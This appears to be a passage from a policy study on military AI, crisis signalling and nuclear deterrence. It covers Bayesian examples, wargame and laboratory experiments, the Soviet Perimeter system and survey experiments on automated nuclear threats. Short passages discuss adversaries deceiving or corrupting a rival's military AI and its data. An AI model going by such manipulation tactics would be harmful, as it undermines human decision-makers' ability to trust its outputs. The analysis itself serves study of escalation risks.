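Players in RAND's game also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Sacks explains that when a government openly switches a weapon to autonomous operation, no human decides whether to fire if the opponent crosses a set line. Automated nuclear threats rely on the same idea. The missile defences off the Senkakus are a poor test of whether this works. China did not attack during the exercise, but nothing in the account indicates that it had planned to, and its next move was against a Japanese port.

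The opponent first has to know about the setting. It can see a destroyer from a satellite, but it usually learns about the ship's software from an announcement, which may be false. Even if it believes the announcement, it may not interpret the setting as the sender intended. It could see full autonomy for missile defences as a threat, or as a routine precaution against missiles too fast for a crew to handle.

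Sacks considers an autonomous naval blockade that will fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching side knows it, both sides understand where the line is, and he considers this the most stable case. If the weapons are unreliable but the approaching side believes they are reliable, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the message has not got through, the approaching side has to guess. If they are unreliable and the message has not got through, neither side knows what will happen when a ship crosses the line. A government using software that learned its behaviour from data could be in this last situation while believing that its weapons are reliable and that the other side knows it.

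### Recognising a step back

RAND judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, says that a system programmed to pursue tactical advantage aggressively might ignore an opponent's attempt to de-escalate or mistake it for preparation for an attack.

Serious crises are rare, so software has few examples of successful de-escalation to learn from. Acts of de-escalation are also ambiguous. Ships that pull back may be going home or regrouping, and a pause in firing may be an offer or a chance to reload. Often only the context shows what an act means, and that context may be a private conversation between two diplomats that no sensor recorded.

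Leaders also combine threats with concessions. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an exercise about a conflict over Taiwan, a human team playing the US National Security Council decided not to use force to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. It also arranged to escort ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. Software that scored each act from friendly to hostile could score them all correctly and still fail to detect that the team was giving way on one point while holding firm on others.

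Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, and that Robert Kennedy reportedly then used a veiled threat of retaliation to drive the negotiations that ended the crisis. The shootdown was the most violent act of the crisis, but it revealed little about what Moscow wanted because Moscow had not authorized it.

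The consequences of mistakes also affect how engineers tune a system. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 enemy movements are genuine steps back. Software that recognises 80 per cent of these, but also mislabels 10 per cent of the other movements as steps back, would report 135, of which only 40 are real. If engineers make the software require stronger evidence, it might mislabel only 1 per cent of the other movements but recognise just 40 per cent of the genuine steps back. About two-thirds of its reports would then be correct, but it would miss 30 of the 50. A navy that fears a surprise attack will probably prefer the stricter version, because it could lose a fleet if it mistook an attack for a retreat. The navy would then overlook most of the opponent's attempts to end the crisis.

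People make these mistakes too, as the American side did in the 2014 simulation. RAND's comparison is a judgement about machines in general. A game with imagined systems, such as RAND's, cannot demonstrate that autonomous systems are less capable of understanding signals, though Sacks makes the stronger claim that recent wargames have "demonstrated" this.

### Signals that people miss

Software might also help by finding weak signals that people overlook. An analyst may notice that a rival's bombers are on alert but not that their fuel deliveries have stopped or that their crews' families are still going on holiday. Software that compares thousands of such details with those from previous years could help a government see that the alert is probably for show. Lin-Greenberg cites a related argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that surveillance drones stabilise crises by revealing a rival's mobilisation,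 which reduces the gaps in information that often lead to war.

Machines could also help each side understand the other. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) argues that AI should help players in wargames understand how an adversary might see events, including what the adversary might have got wrong. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that the most important effect on nuclear strategy will come from machines that help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. In the 2014 simulation, even a program that could not read intentions might have led the American side to consider that China was moving missiles out of a garrison to protect them, if it had listed several possible reasons for the move.

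These benefits depend on the rival not manipulating the evidence. Small traces are informative mainly because nobody left them for an enemy to find, so they become less reliable once the rival learns what the software monitors. An air force that knows its fuel deliveries are being watched, for example, can keep sending lorries with no fuel in them. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception.

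## How an opponent judges a side that decides partly by machine

A government usually has to infer what a rival's leaders intend from what the rival's forces do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives how much a single act should change the government's view. This depends on how often a peaceful rival would act that way compared with a hostile one. If both would do it equally often, the act is no evidence either way, however dramatic it looks.

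### Working back from an act to an intention

Suppose B thinks A is as likely to be peaceful as hostile. B's ships approach one of A's patrols, which holds its fire and turns away. B believes that a peaceful A would show such restraint 90 per cent of the time and a hostile A 30 per cent, since even a government planning an attack often has reasons to wait. Among 100 peaceful rivals and 100 hostile ones, 90 of the peaceful and 30 of the hostile would hold back. Since 90 of those 120 are peaceful, B should raise its estimate that A is peaceful from 50 to 75 per cent.

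Now suppose software settings determine half of the actions B sees A take, and produce restraint 60 per cent of the time, whatever A's leaders intend. B cannot tell which actions came from the settings. A peaceful A now shows restraint 75 per cent of the time (half of 90 plus half of 60) and a hostile A 45 per cent. The same turn away from B's ships raises B's belief that A is peaceful to only 62.5 per cent.

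The same arithmetic applies if the patrol does something alarming, such as firing across a ship's bow. B starts out 50 per cent confident that A is peaceful, and the table shows B's confidence after one act.

| What B sees | A's leaders decide everything | Settings produce half of A's acts |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 75% | 62.5% |
| An alarming act | 12.5% | 31% |

Both kinds of act are now weaker evidence, so B stays closer to its earlier view. This helps rivals who are still calm, because one provocation does less damage. If B would mobilise only when it was more than 80 per cent sure that A was hostile, the alarming act would make it mobilise in the first column but not in the second. The change hurts rivals who have already mobilised and want a way out, because they depend on reassurance. If B would send its ships home only when it was at least 70 per cent sure of peace, the act of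 restraint would be enough in the first column but not in the second. If B started only 20 per cent sure of peace, it would move to 43 per cent after seeing restraint from leaders, but only to 29 per cent if settings produced half of A's acts.

A could make up for weaker evidence by providing more of it, as long as B learns something new from each act of restraint. Three separate acts would take B from even odds to above 95 per cent confidence if leaders decided everything, but B would need to see six if the machine's settings also affected the decisions. If B knows that ten patrol boats all run the same software, it learns little more about A's leaders from ten retreats than from one.

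The example probably exaggerates the damage in two ways. First, it assumes that the software's settings are unrelated to what A's leaders want, though someone in A's government chose or approved them. If a peaceful government's settings produced restraint 80 per cent of the time and a hostile government's 40 per cent, seeing restraint would raise B's belief that A is peaceful to 71 per cent, almost as high as without machines. Second, it compares the software with leaders who control everything their forces do, which is unrealistic, as Jervis's account of the agents in Samoa shows. If software carried out its government's wishes more faithfully than captains do, and B knew this, A's acts would be better evidence of what its leaders want.

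Real governments also don't apply Bayes' rule evenly. A cabinet that already distrusts its rival may attribute a retreat to the software and an attack to the leaders. If settings produce half of A's conduct, B's belief in peace should be 43 per cent after one act of restraint and one alarming act, but it falls to 19 per cent if B discounts only the restraint. Nobody has measured how often governments do this with machines, but it would fit the tendency Jervis describes to see a rival's conduct as hostile and centrally directed.

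### The CSIS experiment

B could make these calculations only if it knew roughly how much of A's conduct came from software. *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, tested how people manage a crisis without that knowledge. CSIS held two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the government of Green, which had a treaty commitment to a small state called Orange. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple were both nuclear powers with a second-strike capability. The researchers invented the countries so that players would bring fewer opinions about real ones into the game.

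The players were randomly assigned to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, which were to deter Purple and limit the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned that it was about as capable as Green's own. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions. The players did not know that Purple was following a script and would escalate in every round regardless of what they did.

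In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe). In the second round, Purple's missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Orange's leaders as well as Green's satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. In these later rounds, the players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network it should affect: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or the weapons themselves. They also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

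The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures, including their mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, the average pressure they applied in the first round, their estimates of the nuclear risk, and their preferred targets.

The informed and uninformed groups spread their pressure differently in the first round. Moves at level 3, which CSIS interprets as probing, made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. The informed players made ten moves at the mildest level, and the uninformed players made four. In the third round, the informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while the uninformed group chose a harder conventional response. This was the only difference in the players' military responses that CSIS reports as statistically significant.

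The players' discussions suggest a reason. Informed players thought Purple's software would pick up weak signals, and they talked about signalling to Purple's leaders and its algorithms at the same time. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know. They also wanted more diplomatic contact, and more surveillance to find out how Purple was using AI, although some feared Purple would respond to this by deploying forces. A government in B's position might behave like this when it cannot tell how much an act reveals about the people behind it.

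### How much the CSIS result can bear

CSIS's first-round counts seem to leave out about ten choices. CSIS gives 14 choices as 36 per cent of the informed group's total and 23 as 60 per cent of the uninformed group's, which implies about 39 and 38 choices, or 77 altogether. If all 29 players had made three choices each, there would have been 87. Some players may have missed the round or chosen fewer than three options. CSIS also says that no player relied on a single instrument of power but that "over 60 percent" used several, which can both be true only if they measure different things. Neither discrepancy overturns the findings, but with samples this small, a few missing choices could change a percentage noticeably.

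The 77 choices were not independent, because each player made up to three of them after talking with the rest of the room, where one persuasive colleague could have swayed everybody. If they had been independent, a gap as wide as that between 36 and 60 per cent would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If each player's three choices were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be about 26 observations, and such a gap would arise by chance about 20 per cent of the time. Level 3 was also one of six levels that the researchers could have singled out, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

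The finding of harder strikes in the third round has a similar weakness. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The result is still plausible, and the players' own explanations support it, but researchers should repeat the experiment before governments plan around it.

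The findings of no difference are also weaker than they look. With about 14 players in each group and one measurement per player, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation. Such a test could easily have missed a moderate effect on how people judged nuclear risk.

CSIS concludes that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own", but its experiment could not show this, because Purple had AI in both groups and only the players' knowledge of it varied. CSIS recommends that later games include a rival without AI. The games also could not show whether probing provokes a rival or whether an informed player's restraint calms one, because the script made Purple escalate no matter what.

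In a market experiment by Normann and Sternberg (2021), people played firms that could collude on prices, and one of the firms might be using an algorithm. Knowing for certain that an algorithm was present did not significantly affect collusion, although participants seemed to see algorithms as more disruptive. People may hold firm opinions about a machine and still act much as they would have otherwise. The CSIS games may show the same pattern until the third round, when the stakes were highest.

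### Playing against computers

Economists have had people play games against computers for more than fifty years, usually because it is a convenient way to control one side. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019; published in a journal in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*) reviewed 90 such experiments, leaving out those that deceived participants. People generally play more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against other people. For example, when players can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, they typically contribute about half as much if the other players are computers.

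People also learn to exploit computers, even when they start out knowing almost nothing about the program and it adapts to what they do. They usually get plenty of practice, often a hundred rounds or more. They do not always succeed. In one market experiment that March describes, participants outperformed several programs that learned from experience but could not beat one that imitated successful rivals.

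*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people cooperate less with machines because they distrust them. In one of its games, the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated in this game and three others, and the share who expected the other side to cooperate.

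| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as they expected a person to, and none of the differences in expectation was statistically significant, but they took advantage of the AI more often. The gap in cooperation nearly disappeared in Stag Hunt, where a player who expects cooperation gains nothing by refusing it. In another game, participants could exploit a partner who had just taken a risk for their benefit, and those who exploited an AI reported significantly less guilt than those who exploited a person.

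Chicken is the closest of these games to brinkmanship, because both players do worst if neither gives way. It is also the game in which the result is least secure. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it than before. They attributed this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to a general caution that may have come from the pandemic.

 

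Newer evidence suggests that the gap can close when people can talk to the machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 234 people played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Participants playing against the language model GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without communication and in 84 per cent after a single chat before play. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With the same chances to talk, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though this difference was borderline significant and faded in the later games.

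People still used different strategies against the model. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was to copy the other player's last move, while the most common against the model was to cooperate whatever it did. The model opened cooperatively and rarely betrayed anyone first, so participants had little reason to guard against it. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When the other side betrayed them, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

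### From the laboratory to governments

The percentages in these games should not be applied to states. The participants were individuals playing for small sums (100 points were worth two dollars in the games Karpus and colleagues ran), with no cabinet, voters or allies to answer to. They also faced only a machine, whereas B's cabinet faces people and software together and can't separate them. Feeling no guilt towards a program matters less when the program belongs to a government that can retaliate. In one version, the AI earned money for an institution and people still exploited it in the Trust game, but Karpus and colleagues say that harming an institution is not the same as harming a particular person.

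The result on exploitation agrees with Lin-Greenberg's evidence that people are readier to attack drones than crewed aircraft, so it may hold for machines in the field. Opponents could probably learn to exploit a program in the field too. Crises are rare, but ships and aircraft from rival states meet constantly in peacetime, and each meeting gives both sides a chance to learn the other's rules. The week of close passes by B's drones could have given B such a chance. If B discovers that A's software never reacts to a ship more than two miles away, B can sail just outside that distance every day. A human captain might tolerate this for a week and then lose patience, and that uncertainty would help keep B further away. But A can change its software's settings overnight, which was not possible with the programs in most experiments.

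Predictable machines can also make a contest more stable. In experimental markets, traders often bid the price of an asset far above its known value because they expect others to do the same. March describes a study in which mispricing fell by half when one person traded against computers and knew that they followed the theoretically correct strategy. Much of the bubble had evidently come from people's uncertainty about one another. Some crises may escalate for the same reason, as each side prepares for what the other might do. A government that knew its rival's software would wait would feel less pressure to escalate. But the experimenter told the traders truthfully how the computers would behave, while a government in a crisis has to rely on its rival's word and its own intelligence.

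### Beliefs that are false but still matter

People form opinions about machines before they have good evidence. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in groups of three. Each picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. A player who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, should pick a number well below 50, and one who expects the others to reason the same way should go lower still. If everyone reasons it through completely, everyone picks zero.

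The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2 per cent against students to 15.3 per cent against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero and four expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize, but both models had picked 50.

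The students who chose zero were wrong about the models but would have won anyway. With two guesses of 50 and one of zero, the target is about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50, so winning alone would not have corrected their belief. A government that overestimates a rival's AI and acts cautiously may likewise see nothing go wrong and conclude that its estimate was right.

The study is small, and the students always played against people first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session where this was most likely, the difference in average guesses was no longer statistically significant. Both models are years out of date. The experiment is better evidence that people credit machines with abilities they have not observed than of what people now believe about machines.

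Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three RAND workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. Their main example is a system for finding and tracking an enemy's nuclear launchers. Such a system can destabilise a crisis even if it never works well, as long as the other side believes that it does.

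Suppose a government has 50 mobile launchers. If it thinks a rival can find 60 per cent of them, it expects 20 to survive a first strike; at 98 per cent, it expects one. In a crisis, a government that expects to keep one launcher has strong reasons to disperse its missiles, put them on higher alert or fire early, even if the true figure is 60 per cent. The rival then sees missiles leaving their garrisons and has to decide what that means, as the American side did in the 2014 simulation. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* adds that a rival might threaten these launchers with sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons alone, so a government may fear losing them even if nobody plans to use nuclear weapons first.

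If an opponent overestimates a system that tracks its launchers, the system's owner would find it hard to correct the mistake. To prove that the software misses 40 per cent of launchers, the owner would have to show which ones, and the opponent would then know how to hide the rest. Simply saying that the system is not very good would convince nobody, since the owner of an excellent system would say the same.

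Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective capability might be even more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that the owner may hope to finish the system soon, and the other side may feel it has to act before then. The specialists disagreed about whether the tracking could work. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could, while a group that included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes thought a country could always hide its launchers by fooling the software. The discussions involved a few dozen people in 2017, so they show the range of informed opinion at the time but don't settle what today's systems can do.

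### Russian and Chinese views

Geist and Lohn see the effect of such beliefs in Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge thermonuclear warhead to the American coast. They interpret it as a response to Russian leaders' fear that American targeting and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate. The drone would have to find its own way past the defences because it is hard to communicate with anything deep underwater. Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide of the weapon in November 2015, and most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. If so, Russia was using the drone as a signal, and its audience had to judge how much of it to believe.

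Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russian and Western governments mean different things by deterrence, and that this will make each side's AI-supported decisions harder for the other to read. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" combines military and non-military measures and continues through peacetime and war. Zatsepina describes a Russian tradition of coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity, early escalation and "reflexive control", which means feeding an opponent information that leads it to make the choice one wants. An act that Russian planners regard as routine deterrence might look to a Western analyst, or to software trained on Western assumptions, like preparation for an attack.

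In the earlier example, the two sides would disagree about how often a peaceful rival does alarming things. Suppose B believes that A would fire a warning shot 70 per cent of the time if hostile and 10 per cent if peaceful. One shot then lowers B's belief that A is peaceful from 50 to 12.5 per cent. But if warning shots are normal for A, and it would fire one 50 per cent of the time even when peaceful, the correct figure is about 42 per cent. B's software could therefore be badly wrong even if it detected the shot perfectly and applied Bayes' rule without error.

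Zatsepina draws on Russian doctrine, official statements and other scholars' research, and makes no claim about what AI Russia's nuclear forces use. She acknowledges that AI might help in several ways, including better threat detection and simulations that help leaders understand a rival's motives, but considers the conditions for these benefits unlikely at present. She identifies a way for decisions to go wrong but doesn't show how often they would. She also focuses more on how Russia thinks about deterrence than on how Russian officers rate American AI.

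Western studies of how an opponent judges a machine have mostly measured how Western participants judge it. The CSIS researchers say their experiment would ideally have included more players from outside the United States. Games in which Americans play the Chinese side are not evidence of what Chinese strategists think of American military AI, and neither is Russian doctrine.

### Probing, deceiving and striking the decision system

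A government that is unsure about a rival's machines can probe them to see how they respond. The uninformed players in the CSIS games tended to favour this, and uncrewed craft make it possible without risking a crew. But a probe may reveal only the software's settings and nothing about the leaders' resolve. If country A's patrols respond mildly to ten probes because an engineer chose a cautious setting, country B may decide that A's leaders are timid and press a demand that those leaders will fight over. The rival may also mistake a probe for the start of an attack.

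An opponent can also try to deceive the machine. Some specialists at the RAND workshops, whom Geist and Lohn call "Subversionists", focused on an adversary's ability to mislead an AI or tamper with its data. They thought this could be stabilising or destabilising. A government has less reason to fire early if it can reliably hide its launchers from a rival's software. But corrupting the software that a rival's leaders use for advice may push them towards a decision that neither side wants.

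Deception also interferes with signalling. The informed players in the CSIS games wanted to signal restraint to Purple's algorithms but also discussed ways to confuse them. Doing both would be hard, because once Purple suspects that someone is manipulating its software, it has reason to distrust whatever the software reports, including Green's genuine signals of restraint.

An opponent can also attack the system that produces the decisions. The informed CSIS players saw this as a way to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were warier of attacking data centres, which often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications. The uninformed players preferred to hit weapons, because they knew what weapons did. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information. At the RAND workshops, participants who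 considered how to defeat a launcher-tracking system proposed attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI. Such an attack would create the same problem. CSIS also warns that blinding a nuclear rival could set off an automated retaliation system.

Such an attack would also make the rival's intentions harder to judge, because forces that lose contact with their leaders fall back on standing orders and preset software. If settings produced 90 per cent of A's acts in the earlier example, instead of half, a patrol that held its fire would raise B's belief that A wanted peace from 50 to only 52.5 per cent. B would have slowed A's decisions, but it would also find it much harder to tell whether A wanted to stop.

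## Handing the decision to a machine as a threat

Software can accidentally make a government's intentions harder to read. But a government can also hand a decision to software on purpose and tell its rival, hoping to make its threat more believable.

The threats that most need a machine to make them credible are the suicidal ones Schelling had in mind, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons over a disputed territory when the other side could retaliate in kind. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because threats to use them offensively lack credibility. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the incursion, but India fought.

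Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. Governments can already raise the risk of nuclear war in a crisis by putting missiles on high alert, staking their reputation on a public threat, or letting lower-ranking officers launch. In each case, unless something malfunctions, a person still has to choose to fire and may refuse. A computer takes the consequences into account only if its programmers designed it to. Reiter, whom they quote, writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". A leader who switches on such a system is like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car and can no longer swerve.

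Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that an opponent who knows exactly what would set off the machine has less reason to test the other side's resolve. But he also suggests that threats may not need a machine, citing research by Rose McDermott and colleagues on revenge, which can lead people to retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. If leaders whose cities had been destroyed would strike back in anger, an opponent should already believe their threat to retaliate. Revenge adds much less credibility to a threat to use nuclear weapons first over a small neighbouring country, which is where automation would add the most.

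### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The main accounts are IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and a passage from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Together they give roughly this sequence:

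1. Soviet leaders who feared an attack switched the system on and gave permission to launch in advance.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors found them, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumed that officials were alive to order a counterattack, and shut down.
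5. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
6. If the people in the bunker decided to fire, command rockets took off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could launch even if their own crews were dead.

People made two of the decisions: leaders activated Perimeter, and an officer in the bunker chose whether to fire. The machine determined when authority passed from the leaders to the officer. That officer might have been a minister sent there during the crisis or, as IEEE Spectrum suggests, a 25-year-old fresh from military academy. He could also have refused to fire, as Petrov refused to pass on a warning he didn't believe. Perimeter therefore did not irrevocably commit the Soviet Union to retaliate, because someone still had to press the button after the leaders were dead.

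In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders considered going further, with a version in which a computer alone would order retaliation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described the system as improved and functioning, but it is unclear what he meant by either word.

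Perimeter was mainly a response to Soviet leaders' fear that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. This differs from the problem Schwartz and Horowitz describe, since few people doubted that the leaders would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Because Perimeter could retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch at the first warning and could wait to see whether the missiles were real. This could have made a crisis safer, provided that Perimeter did not itself falsely detect an attack. A false indication by Perimeter is one of the three main scenarios in the RAND study of how the United States and Russia might stumble into nuclear war.

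The United States built similar signal rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Reiner and Wehsener (2019) write in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that the United States feared accidents and so never combined the rockets with automatic detection to create a dead hand.

### Convincing an opponent that the machine is on

A secret device cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it, though it can reassure the leaders who own it. The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, write that after the United States found out about it, American doctrine signalled that the Soviet leadership would not be a direct target. They don't say when this happened or how they know that Perimeter was the reason. If they are right, the system affected American policy only after the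 United States found out about it.

A government can announce that it has handed the decision to a machine, but the opponent cannot see whether the machine is on, just as it cannot see the autonomy settings on ships. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) for the point that this doubt could weaken the threat. A government is unlikely to show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, the enemy could not be sure that the same code was running, or that the leader had no secret off switch, which would let the leader benefit from the threat without giving up control.

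Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this gives governments a strong incentive to bluff, but they suggest several things that might still persuade an opponent that the claim is true. The government could stake its reputation on the claim by saying publicly that the system is on, or the opponent's spies and intercepts might confirm it. An opponent might also find the claim easier to believe if it came from an autocrat who distrusts his own officers, or from a leader who was losing a war and had little left to protect.

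The government could also demonstrate the system. *System "Perimeter"*, an article on the enthusiast site Military Review, reports that in November 1984 a Soviet command rocket in flight transmitted an order that launched another missile. A test like this shows that the equipment works, but an opponent who watched it would not know in a later crisis whether the system was on.

The threat can work even if the opponent is not certain that the machine is on. If the machine would start a nuclear war, a 20 per cent chance that it is on may be enough to worry a government. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader might stay vague on purpose, to create doubt without the political damage and risk of escalation that an open announcement would bring.

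### Testing automated threats on the public and on MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation strengthens a nuclear threat. Participants read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The researchers chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, it has made no public pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

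In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use them by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support British forces joining an attack that crossed the line.

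| | Study 1 (September 2023) | Study 2 (February 2024) | Study 3 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Threats compared by each participant | No, each read one version | No, each read one version | Yes, each read both |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant effect (about 39% either way) |
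| Effect on support for crossing the line | Down | No significant effect | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. More than 40 per cent in each group still supported crossing it. Britain has promised to defend Estonia as a fellow NATO member, and some participants probably thought Russia was bluffing.

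Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would harm Russia's interests by making people in Britain see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In Study 1, they found no significant change in any of the three. One reason may be that any nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

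For Study 2, they removed the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin in the other version. They thought the original wording might have exaggerated the contrast, since a real system could include an override. The increase in perceived credibility remained, but the fall in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

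The automated threat also had a broader trigger than the ordinary one. Putin threatened to respond if NATO used missiles or aircraft against Russian forces, whereas the software would respond to any detected NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. People could reasonably expect more mistakes with the broader trigger, whether a person or a machine applied it. A version in which Putin promised to fire on that same trigger would separate the effect of automation from the effect of the broader trigger.

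With only 117 MPs, the researchers switched from a between-subjects design, in which each person sees one version, to a within-subjects design, in which everyone sees both, here in random order. Comparing each MP's two answers makes small differences easier to detect than comparing two groups of fewer than 60. But an MP who reads both threats can tell that the researchers are interested in automation and may answer accordingly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research suggesting that such effects are usually not serious. Still, it is hard to say why the MPs differed from the public, because both the people and the design had changed.

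Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. If automation had no effect on any of the three outcomes for MPs, and those outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6 per cent. Few experiments on nuclear threats include serving politicians, so the finding deserves to be taken seriously, but the experiment needs repeating.

Participants in all three studies also received confirmation from two intelligence services that the machine was on, which a real cabinet might never get. The studies therefore test whether an automated threat works once the target believes the machine is on.

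### Whether automation gives the target a reason to comply

A simple model, which is not part of Schwartz and Horowitz's work, shows a problem with using such a machine to change a target's mind. Let p be the chance of a nuclear attack if the target defies the threat and f the chance if it complies. Let C be the target's loss from an attack and b its loss from backing down. Defiance has an expected loss of pC, and compliance has an expected loss of fC + b. The fC term is included because the machine may fire by mistake even if the target complies. Complying is better for the target only if (p − f)C is greater than b.

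The gap between p and f is what matters. In Study 1, automation raised the public's average estimate of p by 12.3 points and of f by over 13, so the gap stayed about the same or shrank slightly. The table shows what this would mean for a target with invented starting values of 40 per cent for p and 10 per cent for f.

| Situation | p | f | Gap | Complying pays if an attack would be worse than backing down by a factor of more than |
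|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader decides | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 3.3 |
| A machine decides and stays on after the target complies | 52% | 23% | 29 points | 3.4 |
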